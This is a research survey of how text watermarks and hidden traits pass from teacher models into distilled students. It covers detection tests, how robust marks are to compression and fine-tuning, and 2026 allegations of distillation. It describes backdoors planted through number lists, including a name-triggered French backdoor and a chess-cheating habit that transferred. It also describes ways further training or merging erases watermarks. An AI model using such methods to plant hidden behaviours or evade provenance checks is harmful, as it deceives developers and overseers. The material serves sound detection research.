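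Much of the gap in evidence comes from whether testers can access a student's predictions or only the text it writes. In the TextSeal experiments, Sander and colleagues found overwhelming evidence in the predictions of very similar students, although they tested on the students' own training traces, which made detection easier. Such students learn a bias, but little of it appears in the text they write.

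The shorter window, the more varied text and full fine-tuning also favoured the 2024 experiments, as did the strong boost of their green-list watermark.

The amount of marked text explains less than one might expect. Ten per cent of 1,900 traces is only 190, but each is long. If they were about as long as the traces in the TextSeal experiments, they held roughly half a million tokens in total, not much less than the 700,000 tokens in the 5% share in 2024.

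The strength of the inherited mark also depends on the rest of the training set. In both studies, the rest was unmarked text from the same teacher, which uses the same phrases without the bias and so dilutes it. Suppose a window occurs 100 times in the marked text, and a green token follows it half the time instead of the usual quarter. If the training set also includes nine times as much unmarked text from the same teacher, with another 900 occurrences of the window, a green token follows the window 27.5% of the time overall. If the unmarked text instead comes from human writers and contains the window only 100 times, the figure is 37.5%.

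Sander and colleagues tested this by filling the other 90% of a training set with human-written conversations. The average log₁₀ p-value was −32, compared with −15 when the other 90% was unmarked text from the teacher. If both tests scored the same number of predictions, the bias was about one and a half times as large with the human-written text. Sander and colleagues suggest that the human-written text shared fewer token sequences with the watermarked text than the teacher's unmarked text did, which fits the example.

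A developer who mixes a teacher's answers with human writing may therefore be easier to detect than these experiments imply. But a provider cannot count on detecting a 5% share of teacher answers from the student's replies alone, especially if the watermark uses a long window. Chang and colleagues varied the share only at k = 3, so the share their test would need with a shorter window is unknown.

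### Marks learned during pretraining

Most of these studies involved fine-tuning existing models. In their 2025 exam-question study, Sander and colleagues instead pretrained models. Pretraining is the much longer first stage, in which a model learns from general text. They trained models with 135 million, 360 million and one billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each.

Training took 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each. Between steps 2,500 and 7,500, the researchers replaced 4, 8 or 16 ordinary batches with batches of watermarked questions. The table shows the average log₁₀ of the p-value for the one-billion-parameter models. The figures in brackets are the gains in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers worded the prompts differently from the training text.

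| Batches of questions | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | Part of MMLU (325,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 4 | −3.0 (+4.3) | −1.2 (+3.1) | −5.7 (+5.1) |
| 8 | −5.5 (+9.5) | −4.5 (+9.9) | below −12 (+10.2) |
| 16 | below −12 (+18.2) | below −12 (+24.9) | below −12 (+23.5) |

Four watermarked batches out of 10,000, or 0.04% of the training data, gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ on the MMLU questions. That share of the data is far below the 5% in the fine-tuning experiments, so the watermarked share alone is a poor guide to whether a mark will be detectable. In the MMLU test, the model had seen the same text several times, and the auditor had an exact copy of it.

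Longer marked text also produced stronger evidence. After eight batches, accuracy rose by about ten points on all three sets, but the evidence was strongest for MMLU, the longest set, and weakest for ARC-Challenge, the shortest.

Smaller models needed more repetition to learn the mark. Accuracy on MMLU rose by about six points after 4 batches for the largest model, 8 for the middle one and 16 for the smallest, and at those points the p-value for the mark was around 10⁻⁵ in all three. The strength of the mark therefore rose with how much of the questions the model had memorised.

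The mark also lasted through later training. After the last batch of questions, every model trained on ordinary text for at least 2,500 more steps, or roughly 2.5 billion tokens. But the learning rate was falling towards zero during those steps, so they changed the model less than the same amount of earlier training would have.

Other conditions also favoured detection. The watermark was strong, with δ = 4, and the models that rephrased the questions shared a tokenizer with the models trained on them. The researchers point out that the test would fail if a developer trained the model to predict only the answers, with the questions as context. The watermark was in the questions, and a model learns a watermark only from the tokens it is trained to predict.

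### Compression and merging

Developers often compress a student after distillation to make it cheaper to run. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Chang and colleagues applied both to 100 students. The results below are for a three-token window and the gradient test at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Compression | GSM8K accuracy | Students detected |
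|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 95% |
| 8-bit quantization | 70.0% | 99% |
| 10% of weights pruned | 77.3% | 94% |
| 20% pruned | 57.6% | 82% |
| 30% pruned | 28.9% | 26% |
| 4-bit quantization (nf4) | 41.2% | 79% |
| 4-bit quantization (int4) | 45.4% | 25% |

The researchers count a student as usable if it keeps at least 90% of its original accuracy. Only 8-bit quantization and 10% pruning met that threshold, so they conclude that compression weakens detection only when it also makes the student unusable. This conclusion depends partly on their simple compression methods, because better ones can store a model at four bits per weight with little loss of quality.

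Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether a distilled watermark survives compression. They deliberately distilled a green-list watermark with a one-token window into Llama 2 7B, as Gu and colleagues had done, and looked for it in 200-token passages. At a 5% false-positive rate, their test flagged 99% of the passages before compression, 98% to 99% after 4-bit quantization by three methods, and at least 98% after pruning half of the weights. The compressed models still wrote fluently. Compression aims to change a model's behaviour as little as possible, so it is not surprising that it also preserves a learned bias.

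Merging damages the mark more. It combines the weights of two models, usually to give one model the abilities of both. Gloaguen and colleagues merged the watermarked Llama with its unwatermarked original in different proportions. Detection fell from 99% to 82% when the original contributed 30%, to 50% when it contributed half, and to 17% when it contributed 70%. This is a severe test because the original has no watermark. According to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), the mark survives better when one of the two models is the watermarked model as it was before any further fine-tuning.

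### Further training after distillation

A developer may also keep training the student on unwatermarked text. Each time this text contains a window from the earlier training, it pushes the student back towards the ordinary choice of next token.

In 2024, Sander and colleagues tried to remove the mark by fine-tuning a student again on human-written conversations from a collection called OASST1. Watermarked text had made up 10% of the student's earlier training data. The average log₁₀ of the p-value in the open-weight test rose from −15 to −8. If both tests scored the same number of predictions, the student kept about 70% of its bias. The auditor used new text from the teacher, so the result doesn't depend on the student's memory of particular training examples.

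Gloaguen and colleagues found larger losses in the text a model writes. Their test detected the watermark 99% of the time before further fine-tuning, and the table shows how often it still did afterwards.

| Text used for further fine-tuning | Steps | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 500 | 35% | 76% |
| General web pages | 2,500 | 22% | 52% |
| Mathematics | 500 | 75% | 99% |
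| Mathematics | 2,500 | 55% | 99% |

These figures come from tests on news-like text. Web pages share more phrases with news than mathematics does, which would explain why training on them erased more of the mark. When the researchers both trained and tested models on mathematics, detection dropped much more. Further training therefore weakens the mark fastest in the subject it covers.

The amount of watermarked training also mattered. In a second experiment with the small GPT-2 architecture, one model learned the watermark from about 40 million tokens and another from about nine billion. After 2,500 steps of further training on mathematics, the test detected the mark in 48% of passages from the first model and 81% from the second, at a 1% false-positive rate. It detected the mark in 91% of passages from a third model, which had learned from nine billion watermarked tokens since the start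 of its pretraining. After further training on web pages instead, the detection rates were closer together, at 47%, 63% and 57% respectively.

Chang and colleagues tested the effect of further training on students that had been trained on reasoning traces. They used two sets of unmarked traces, one with 950 programming and 950 science problems, and one with 1,206 mathematics problems in eight languages. They also tried GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the student writes several answers to each problem and learns to favour the ones that score best. The table shows the percentage of students detected with a three-token window at a 1% false-positive rate.

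| Further training | Gradient test | Token count | Open-weight test on the original traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and science traces | 1 | 3 | 95 |
| Multilingual mathematics traces | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| GRPO on school mathematics | 93 | 0 | 100 |
| GRPO on logic puzzles | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| GRPO on following instructions | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Reinforcement learning barely affected the gradient test at this threshold, probably for two reasons. The student trains on its own answers, which already contain the inherited bias, so no outside text corrects it. The training was also light, moving the weights a total distance of 0.05 to 0.25, compared with 4.7 for the programming and science traces. Each type of GRPO run involved only 10 to 20 students, and a longer run might have a larger effect.

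By contrast, training on the programming and science traces hid the mark from the gradient test. The test detected 95% of the students before this training and 1% afterwards, the rate expected by chance. The open-weight test still identified 95%. The developer would have lost little performance, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points on GSM8K and fell by 2.6 on the harder Math-500 problems.

Programming and science traces hid the mark more thoroughly than mathematics traces did, even though the audit used mathematics problems. One possible reason is that the mathematics traces were in eight languages, so they probably shared fewer phrases with the original English traces than the English programming and science traces did. The programming and science set was also larger and moved the students' weights further.

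With a one-token window, the token count, which is the simpler black-box test, still detected 39% of the students at a 5% false-positive rate after training on programming and science traces, while the gradient test detected 3%. The gradient test may be more sensitive to general changes in how a student writes because it uses everything in the student's replies, whereas the token count uses only which words follow which windows.

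The gap between 1% and 95% arises partly because the tests measure different things. The gradient test used replies to new problems, while the open-weight test used training traces that the student had memorised. When Chang and colleagues ran the open-weight test on other prompts, detection fell by 41 to 87 percentage points. An auditor who can only send prompts might therefore find no evidence, even where one who has those traces and can read the student's predictions could find strong evidence.

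## What a planted signal shows about other hidden structure

Researchers can use a watermark to study how other hidden structure in text passes from teacher to student. A teacher's text may contain many unintended regularities, which are hard to follow into a student because nobody knows exactly what to look for. With a watermark, the provider knows which tokens the key favours after every window. Researchers can also have the same teacher answer the same prompts with the watermark switched off, as a control. And because the key has no influence on a student that was never exposed to the watermark, they can calculate the test's false alarm rate.

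The experiments support the conclusion that statistical structure that readers cannot see can pass from a teacher's text into a student, even one from another model family, with no clear loss of performance. Quality filters do not stop it. Students in the TextSeal experiment inherited the watermark even though the researchers kept only complete solutions with correct answers. The best evidence for transfer between model families comes from Chang and colleagues, whose main teacher was a DeepSeek version of Alibaba's Qwen and whose students included Llama and Gemma models. The 2024 experiment by Sander and colleagues is weaker evidence on this point because Meta developed both the teacher and the student.

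The inheritance of a watermark shows that text can carry hidden structure into a student, but not that a teacher's preferences, biases or backdoors (behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger) would pass in the same way. The sampler adds the watermark and leaves the teacher's weights unchanged, so the result doesn't show what the teacher's own dispositions add to the text. Other researchers have tested that directly.

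### Preferences in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the best-known case in *Subliminal learning* (2025). They gave a teacher a system prompt such as "You love owls" and had it continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest, without the system prompt. The student often acquired the teacher's preference for owls. They called this subliminal learning because the training text is unrelated in meaning to the trait.

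The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a teacher with a preference for cats, using the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model as teacher and student. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with a rank-1 LoRA named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly when the researchers used 500,000 lists.

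### Why a shared base model matters

In most of these experiments, the trait passes only if the student starts from the same base model as the teacher. A short calculation shows why this might matter. Suppose the base model has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how fast each output changes with each weight. The student starts at θ₀ and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step has the direction

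JᵀJd,

and its component along d is proportional to

dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖², which is never negative.

So the student moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so there is no particular reason for its step to line up with d. Even if the step did line up, the same change to different weights would not produce the same trait.

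Cloud and colleagues also devised a small demonstration, which Feng and colleagues repeated. The teacher and student are image networks with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student can then classify digits, although its training included no digits or labels.

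The theorem concerns small steps and doesn't establish how much of the trait the student will acquire, so it is compatible with the 3% result. It also assumes that the student has access to the teacher's full outputs. Sampled text contains the same differences but with much more noise.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for language models. As a model reads text, it computes many numbers, called activations, for each token. Adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can push the model towards a trait. The researchers found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts largely like a steering vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they reversed the matching change in a trained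 student, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared.

The vector also affects which numbers the teacher writes, in a way that depends on the teacher's weights. A student with the same starting weights can imitate the numbers by learning the vector, and so acquire the love of cats too. In a different model, a love of cats may not help predict the numbers. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen and OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote with the same trait.

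### What crosses between model families

A watermark needs no such link inside the model, because the auditor tests for the same word association that the training text contains. If the key favours "small" after "a very", the teacher's text contains "a very small" unusually often, and any model that learns to predict the text can learn this pattern. In subliminal learning, the student trains on numbers and the researchers test for a preference for cats. A student from another family may learn the teacher's number habits well, but its weights do not connect those habits with cats.

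A preference can still pass weakly between model families. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million lists from the Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat in a few per cent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers.

Traits pass between model families more easily when the text contains clues to them. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference, such as one for Catholicism, answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove any answer that seems to refer to the preference. Draganov and colleagues found that such preferences could still pass between model families. But Feng and colleagues found that about one example in 200 in the Catholicism data contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". When they had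 a different model filter a new set of answers from the same teacher, students trained on this set with a rank-1 LoRA named Catholicism about half as often. Subtle clues in the wording therefore probably explain a good part of the transfer.

In another check, using image models, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, 2026) put two marks into a teacher's outputs. They trained the teacher to produce the first in its features and added the second directly to its class scores. Students that imitated the features inherited only the first mark, and students that imitated the scores inherited only the second. They also detected the marks in 39 of 40 students with other architectures. A hidden signal can therefore cross between architectures if the student imitates an output that contains it. Which output the student imitates seems to matter more than whether the signal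 comes from the teacher's weights or is added to its outputs.

### Word associations and dispositions

A student that has picked up a preference for cats may mention them in stories and everyday advice as well as in answers about animals. Inheriting a watermark instead means learning many separate associations, each tied to a window of tokens that recurred in the training text. Changing the capacity available for training has opposite effects on the preference and the watermark.

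| | Small capacity | Large capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited watermark: students flagged by the gradient test | 16% at LoRA rank 16 | 100% at LoRA rank 512 |
| Preference for cats: answers naming the cat | 87% at LoRA rank 1 | 3% with full fine-tuning |

A watermark seems to need room for many small changes, whereas a simple preference needs very little. Feng and colleagues reduced the rank-2 LoRA of a student with a preference for owls to the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. The student named the owl in 98% of its answers, as often as before. In another experiment, a rank-128 student never named the cat after ordinary training, but did so 78% of the time when the researchers penalised large changes to the LoRA weights. They suggest that such limits make the student less likely to memorise individual lists and more likely to learn a simpler solution, which happens to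 include the preference.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also describes the signal as low-dimensional. Students in that study matched the teacher's activations on randomly chosen dimensions. Those that matched 500 dimensions stayed close to the teacher's level of bias, and transfer largely disappeared only when students matched a single dimension.

The comparison in the table is loose because the two studies used different models, data and measures, and Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank. With 500,000 lists, they found almost no difference between ranks. Still, the results suggest that a watermark is a poor gauge of whether a preference has passed to the student. A developer who fine-tunes all the weights on a modest amount of text could end up with a clearly marked student that lacks the teacher's preferences. Training a very small LoRA could instead produce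 a student that has those preferences but no clear watermark.

Traits also overlap, unlike watermark keys. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares 30 traits in teachers with the same 30 in students and finds consistent clusters of related traits. Different watermark keys produce unrelated lists, so learning the lists from one key does not bring a student closer to learning those from another.

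### Rare triggers, backdoors and skills

A watermark influences most uncertain tokens, so the test can add up a slight bias over many positions. In the Llama experiment, a green share of about 25.4% instead of 25% was enough for a p-value of 10⁻⁵ over 225,000 predictions. If a bias of the same size affected only one position in a thousand, only 225 predictions would be relevant. The expected excess would be less than one green token, while chance alone would typically move the count by six or seven. The success of watermark tests is therefore little evidence that similar tests could detect a signal that appears in only a few examples.

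A backdoor can nevertheless pass through text in which its trigger never appears. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Each teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and a student from the same base model trained on about 90,000 of these lists. The three students answered in French to an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names, ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%, and to none of the prompts with male names or no names. The teachers answered in French to 95.5% of prompts with female names and to none of the others.

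The researchers made this transfer easier by keeping the half of the lists that were most characteristic of the teacher and by training the students on the teacher's next-token probabilities. Another student, with a different teacher, trained only on the numbers themselves. It first answered in French after seeing about 3.4 million lists, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17%. By contrast, a distortion-free watermark exists only in the sampled text, so a student trained on the teacher's original probabilities would not inherit it.

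Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a skill. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer ordinary instructions. After removing anything related to counting or spelling, they kept 11,000 instructions with their answers. A student trained on these improved from 27.3% to 44.1% on letter-counting questions, while a control student trained on the untrained model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. When the researchers restricted both models' LoRA training to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, the student reached 59.8%.

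The hidden skill did not pass to Nemotron, an Nvidia model from a different family than the teacher, even though the teacher's answers were ordinary prose. Nemotron's accuracy was 9.5% after training on the skilled teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the control answers. It could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its next-token probabilities for lists of numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These results weaken the objection that subliminal learning is limited to trivial preferences, although the researchers chose artificial settings to show that such transfer is possible.

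Blank and colleagues had concluded that subliminal learning requires an adaptive optimiser, a training program that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Feng and colleagues obtained it without one when they used enough different lists. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, also obtained it without an adaptive optimiser or LoRA. They used a steering vector to bias the teacher. This bias transferred more reliably than one from a system prompt, and could make students favour a specific phrase of several words.

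In all these studies, the researchers created the trait themselves and knew what to look for, but even then a test can miss it. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. For a bias that nobody has noticed, an auditor has no key, no list of favoured answers, and usually no unbiased version of the teacher from which to train a clean control. Unknown signals therefore have no equivalent of the watermark test, whose false-alarm rate can be calculated.

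### Hidden preferences in a judge's scores

In reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, a student trains on its own answers instead of another model's text, and a second model can score those answers as a judge. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge's hidden preference could pass to the student through these scores.

The students wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge, a copy of the student's base model that preferred a particular animal, scored each list by the probability it gave that list. The researchers trained pairs of students from the same starting weights, with judges that preferred different animals. Comparing the two students in each pair cancelled the effects that their judges had in common.

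Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the lists did not meet their format requirements. In 17 of the remaining 46, they found a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's animal. For two combinations, they repeated the training without the part of the reward that differed between the judges, and the shift disappeared.

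The shifts were very small, with a typical one changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the paired students. The researchers checked the students' sampled answers in twelve combinations. The names changed in only two, and neither result is firm after allowing for twelve tests. As with a watermark, a model can change measurably inside without its behaviour changing noticeably.

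Judges from the other model family produced no detectable transfer. Their scores reflected their preferences, but they favoured different lists from the ones that would have moved the student. The exception was that all the judges tended slightly to favour invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, so here too the pattern the families shared was visible in the text.

### Radioactive Feedback

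Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, deliberately used scores to plant a preference. The provider starts with features of an answer that can take two acceptable forms. Code can use double or single quotation marks, for example, and a mathematical solution can end with "Therefore" or "So". The provider registers one form of each feature as preferred. An evaluator then scores the student's answers from 0 to 100, with instructions to adjust its ordinary score s to

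r = s + 5cφ.

Here φ is +1 for one form and −1 for the other, and c is +1 or −1 depending on which form the provider registered. The evaluator keeps the result between 0 and 100. It makes no adjustment if s is below 60 or if the answer shows neither form clearly. Each prompt tests only one feature.

Suppose two programs each deserve 80 points, but the provider prefers double quotation marks. The program that uses them gets 85 and the other gets 75. The student's developer sees only these final scores, and the evaluator never supplies an answer to copy.

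Small adjustments can have a large effect because the student learns by comparing its own 16 answers to each prompt. If several are about equally good, the adjustment decides which of them the student learns to favour. In a simplified model of the training, the adjustments multiply the odds of one answer over another by

e^((δ₁ − δ₂)/β),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the adjustments to the two answers, and β sets how strongly the training holds the student to its original behaviour. Li and colleagues use this only as a qualitative guide, since the actual training rescales the scores within each group of answers.

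They compared each marked student with one trained on the same evaluator's unadjusted scores. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the preferred form among correct answers that clearly used one form or the other. The first four rows each give results on two test sets.

| Student | Feature | Increase in the preferred form |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Quotation marks in code | 17.7 and 33.3 |
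| Llama 3 8B | "Therefore" or "So" | 43.6 and 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Quotation marks in code | 9.8 and 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | "Therefore" or "So" | 6.0 and 11.8 |
| Nine combinations of student and evaluator | Four features together | 7.6 to 15.4 |

The largest student, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned preferences between problem-solving methods. One preference was between counting possibilities directly and using inclusion–exclusion, which adds up overlapping groups and then corrects for the overlaps. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the evaluator, the preferred methods became 8.9 to 19.1 percentage points more common on six sets of problems the student had not trained on. The adjustment did not reduce the student's accuracy on any of them.

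To detect marked students, Li and colleagues counted the correct answers that used the preferred form, subtracted those that used the other form, and divided by the number of prompts. They ran this test in two settings, one with Llama students and one with the large Qwen students. For each setting, they trained 100 reference models without the registered preferences, half on ordinary scores and half on scores adjusted for unrelated features. A suspect had to score higher than all 100, which gives a p-value of 1/101.

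All eight marked models passed. The lowest scored 6.6, compared with 1.15 and 1.50 for the best reference models in the two settings. None of the 40 control models from other families crossed the threshold.

The gap is wide, but the eight models came from only two sets of registered preferences, with four training runs each. Four features with two forms each allow only 16 possible sets, so an unrelated model might have similar preferences by chance. It is much less likely to match a watermark key by chance. The p-value is also valid only if the reference models are a fair comparison for the suspect model.

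The preferences largely persisted after further training on ordinary conversations. Llama's gains on the two mathematics tests fell from 43.6 to 39.2 points and from 64.9 to 58.4. Rewarding the opposite forms weakened the preferences far more, reducing the large Qwen student's gain from 15.4 points to 1.8.

These preferences are closer to behavioural traits than a token watermark is. The student learns a choice that it can apply to new problems, such as which method to use, and the change can be large enough for a user to notice. But the preference is less hidden than a watermark or a subliminal trait, because anyone can see the quotation marks in the student's answers and only the provider's plan to reward them is secret. This probably explains why the preferences passed from GPT-6 Astra to Llama and Qwen students, while Kim and Choi detected no transfer between families. The evaluators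 were following explicit instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that a bias in an evaluator's weights would pass to students as readily.

### A lower bound or a special case

One can read radioactivity as a lower bound on what survives distillation. A watermark is in some ways hard to learn, because its favoured tokens have no connection with meaning and change with every window. A teacher's favourite phrases, or a constant slant in its wording, would push a student in the same direction in many contexts, so the student should learn them more easily. Similarly, students learned a single fixed green list almost as strongly as the teacher displayed it. This reading is convincing for frequent regularities in wording.

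The watermark may also be a special case, because its designers built it to be detected. Unlike most accidental signals, it affects text throughout, stays the same from one response to the next, and lets its owner combine a million observations into one test.

For preferences and other dispositions, the second reading has better support. A preference can pass strongly under training conditions that leave little of a watermark, and it can fail to pass under conditions that suit a watermark, so the strength of one doesn't limit the strength of the other. A student that tests negative for the watermark may still have its teacher's biases. A positive test is evidence of training on the teacher's text, but it doesn't show that any particular bias came with it. Researchers could measure the relationship directly by giving one teacher both a watermark and a known preference, then testing its students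 for both at different LoRA ranks and amounts of data.

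## What a positive test proves about unauthorized distillation

Several American AI companies accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. An inherited watermark could support part of such an accusation, because a positive test can show that a student trained on text generated with a particular key. The accuser would still need other evidence to establish how the developer obtained the text and whether it had permission to use it.

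### The evidence behind the 2026 allegations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

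None of this evidence involved a watermark. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns, also without mentioning a watermark. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic began to watermark the text of new Claude models in August 2026, after all the exchanges it counted in these campaigns. A student trained on those exchanges could not have inherited the watermark, so no watermark test can confirm or refute these allegations.

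The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar allegations in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They name six companies, which they say took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They list the models they say DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled but do not explain how they know. The list for DeepSeek covers late 2024 to mid-2025 but includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The agencies advise companies to monitor accounts, share information and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Their summary does not mention watermarks.

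Just Security, a website on law and national security, reports that OpenAI also alleged to a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, gives early evidence that new defences cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that this was measured by the number of reasoning tokens extracted. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) says the defences limit access to Claude's reasoning, block attempts to extract it and make repeated attempts more expensive. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. These measures reduce the amount of text a distiller can collect, whereas a watermark test checks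 for the effects of text already collected.

### What commercial watermarks are for

Google marks Gemini's text with SynthID-Text, and Anthropic uses a watermark based on the same scheme. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* that Anthropic's watermark applies worldwide to Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026, including through the API and other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic adopted it as it signed a European Union code of practice on making AI-generated content recognisable, which Google and Meta also announced they would sign.

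Neither Keverenge nor Simons (2026, *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*) reports any statement by Anthropic about models trained on the marked text. Much of the research on using watermarks to detect such training comes from Meta, where Sander and Chang work.

Two features of Claude's watermark limit its value as evidence of distillation. Anthropic told users that nobody can trace the mark to a particular person, organization or chat, so a positive test would not reveal which account collected the text. The watermark is also weaker in code, and coding was a main target of all three campaigns that Anthropic described in February.

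### From a p-value to an accusation

Chang and colleagues conclude from a positive result that the suspect model trained on the teacher's keyed text, because they see no other way its replies could depend on the key. But the replies would also depend on the key if the suspect model's provider forwarded requests to the teacher and returned the teacher's answers. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi models. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did the same with selected requests from users of certain coding tools.

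If a company forwards requests to a watermarked teacher, a black-box auditor may find the watermark in the replies even if the company's model never trained on marked text. The strength of the mark would be a clue, because the teacher's text usually shows a clear mark within a few hundred tokens, while a student's may need hundreds of thousands. An auditor should therefore score individual replies as well as the whole collection, and send requests through several kinds of software. If the developer has published the model's weights, the auditor can avoid the problem by running the model independently.

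Once the auditor has ruled out forwarding, a positive test is good evidence that the student trained on the teacher's text, but that training may have been legitimate. Companies routinely distil their own models, and some let others distil them too. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot used includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI publishes under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it.

The test also does not measure how much the student gained. Some of Chang and colleagues' Gemma students carried a clear mark although they had learned little mathematics. The gain also depends on the kind of text. In Anthropic's own evaluation, as 许 reports, a model distilled from Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, and one distilled from summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. If both kinds of text carried the watermark, both students could test positive. Sokhansanj (2026),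 in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation actually contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models. Answering that for a particular student would require training a second copy without the teacher's text, which usually only the developer could do.

A negative test is weak evidence of innocence. The test can miss a faint watermark, and further training can hide one. A student can also learn from a teacher without training on much of its text. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and a student that learns from grades never sees the watermarked text. Chang and colleagues also cite work in which researchers expanded a teacher's answers and short summaries into full reasoning traces, which gave students much of the benefit of the original traces. The model that does the expanding writes most of the words in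 such traces, so the student could gain the teacher's skills but little of its watermark.

### Indirect routes

A student can also acquire the watermark even if its developer has never queried the teacher. The experiments described so far do not show how often this would happen, because the students in them received the teacher's watermarked text directly.

The public web is the broadest route for watermarked text to reach another model. Claude's watermark stays in text that people copy and publish, so a developer who trains on web pages will include some watermarked text. Some of that text will be human writing that Claude only proofread, with the watermark confined to the corrections.

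A rough calculation shows when this could matter. Suppose 1% of the occurrences of each window on the web come from marked text, where green tokens follow half the time instead of the usual quarter. Green tokens then follow 25.25% of the time overall. If a student learned that frequency exactly, an open-weight test would need about 550,000 independent predictions to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁵, fewer than the million or more in the TextSeal tests. If marked text supplied only 0.1% of the occurrences, the test would need about 55 million.

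Real students would learn only part of this bias, and many windows would appear too rarely to learn from. Black-box tests would probably miss such a small share, since even the gradient test did no better than chance at a 10% share with a three-token window. Accidental contamination is therefore mainly a problem for the most sensitive tests.

Decoy keys do not protect against this error. They show how well an unused key might match the student by chance, but nobody has published text marked with them, so they can't show whether the student learned the real watermark from the web. A better control would be other models trained on web pages from the same period by developers who had not distilled the teacher. If those models also tested positive, the web would be a likely source of the student's watermark signal.

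Shared datasets are another route, and they can contain far more of the teacher's text. OpenR1-Math, which supplied the problems for Chang and colleagues' experiments, is public and includes reasoning traces written by DeepSeek's R1. If R1 had used a watermark, any model trained on those traces could have acquired it. Hired annotators who secretly use a chatbot could also add watermarked text to training data.

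Companies can also buy transcripts of private conversations. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, whose suppliers had recorded them from people using Claude through other applications or routing services. Anthropic treats the purchase as part of an illicit distillation operation, but a watermark test would give the same result whether or not the buyer knew where the transcripts came from.

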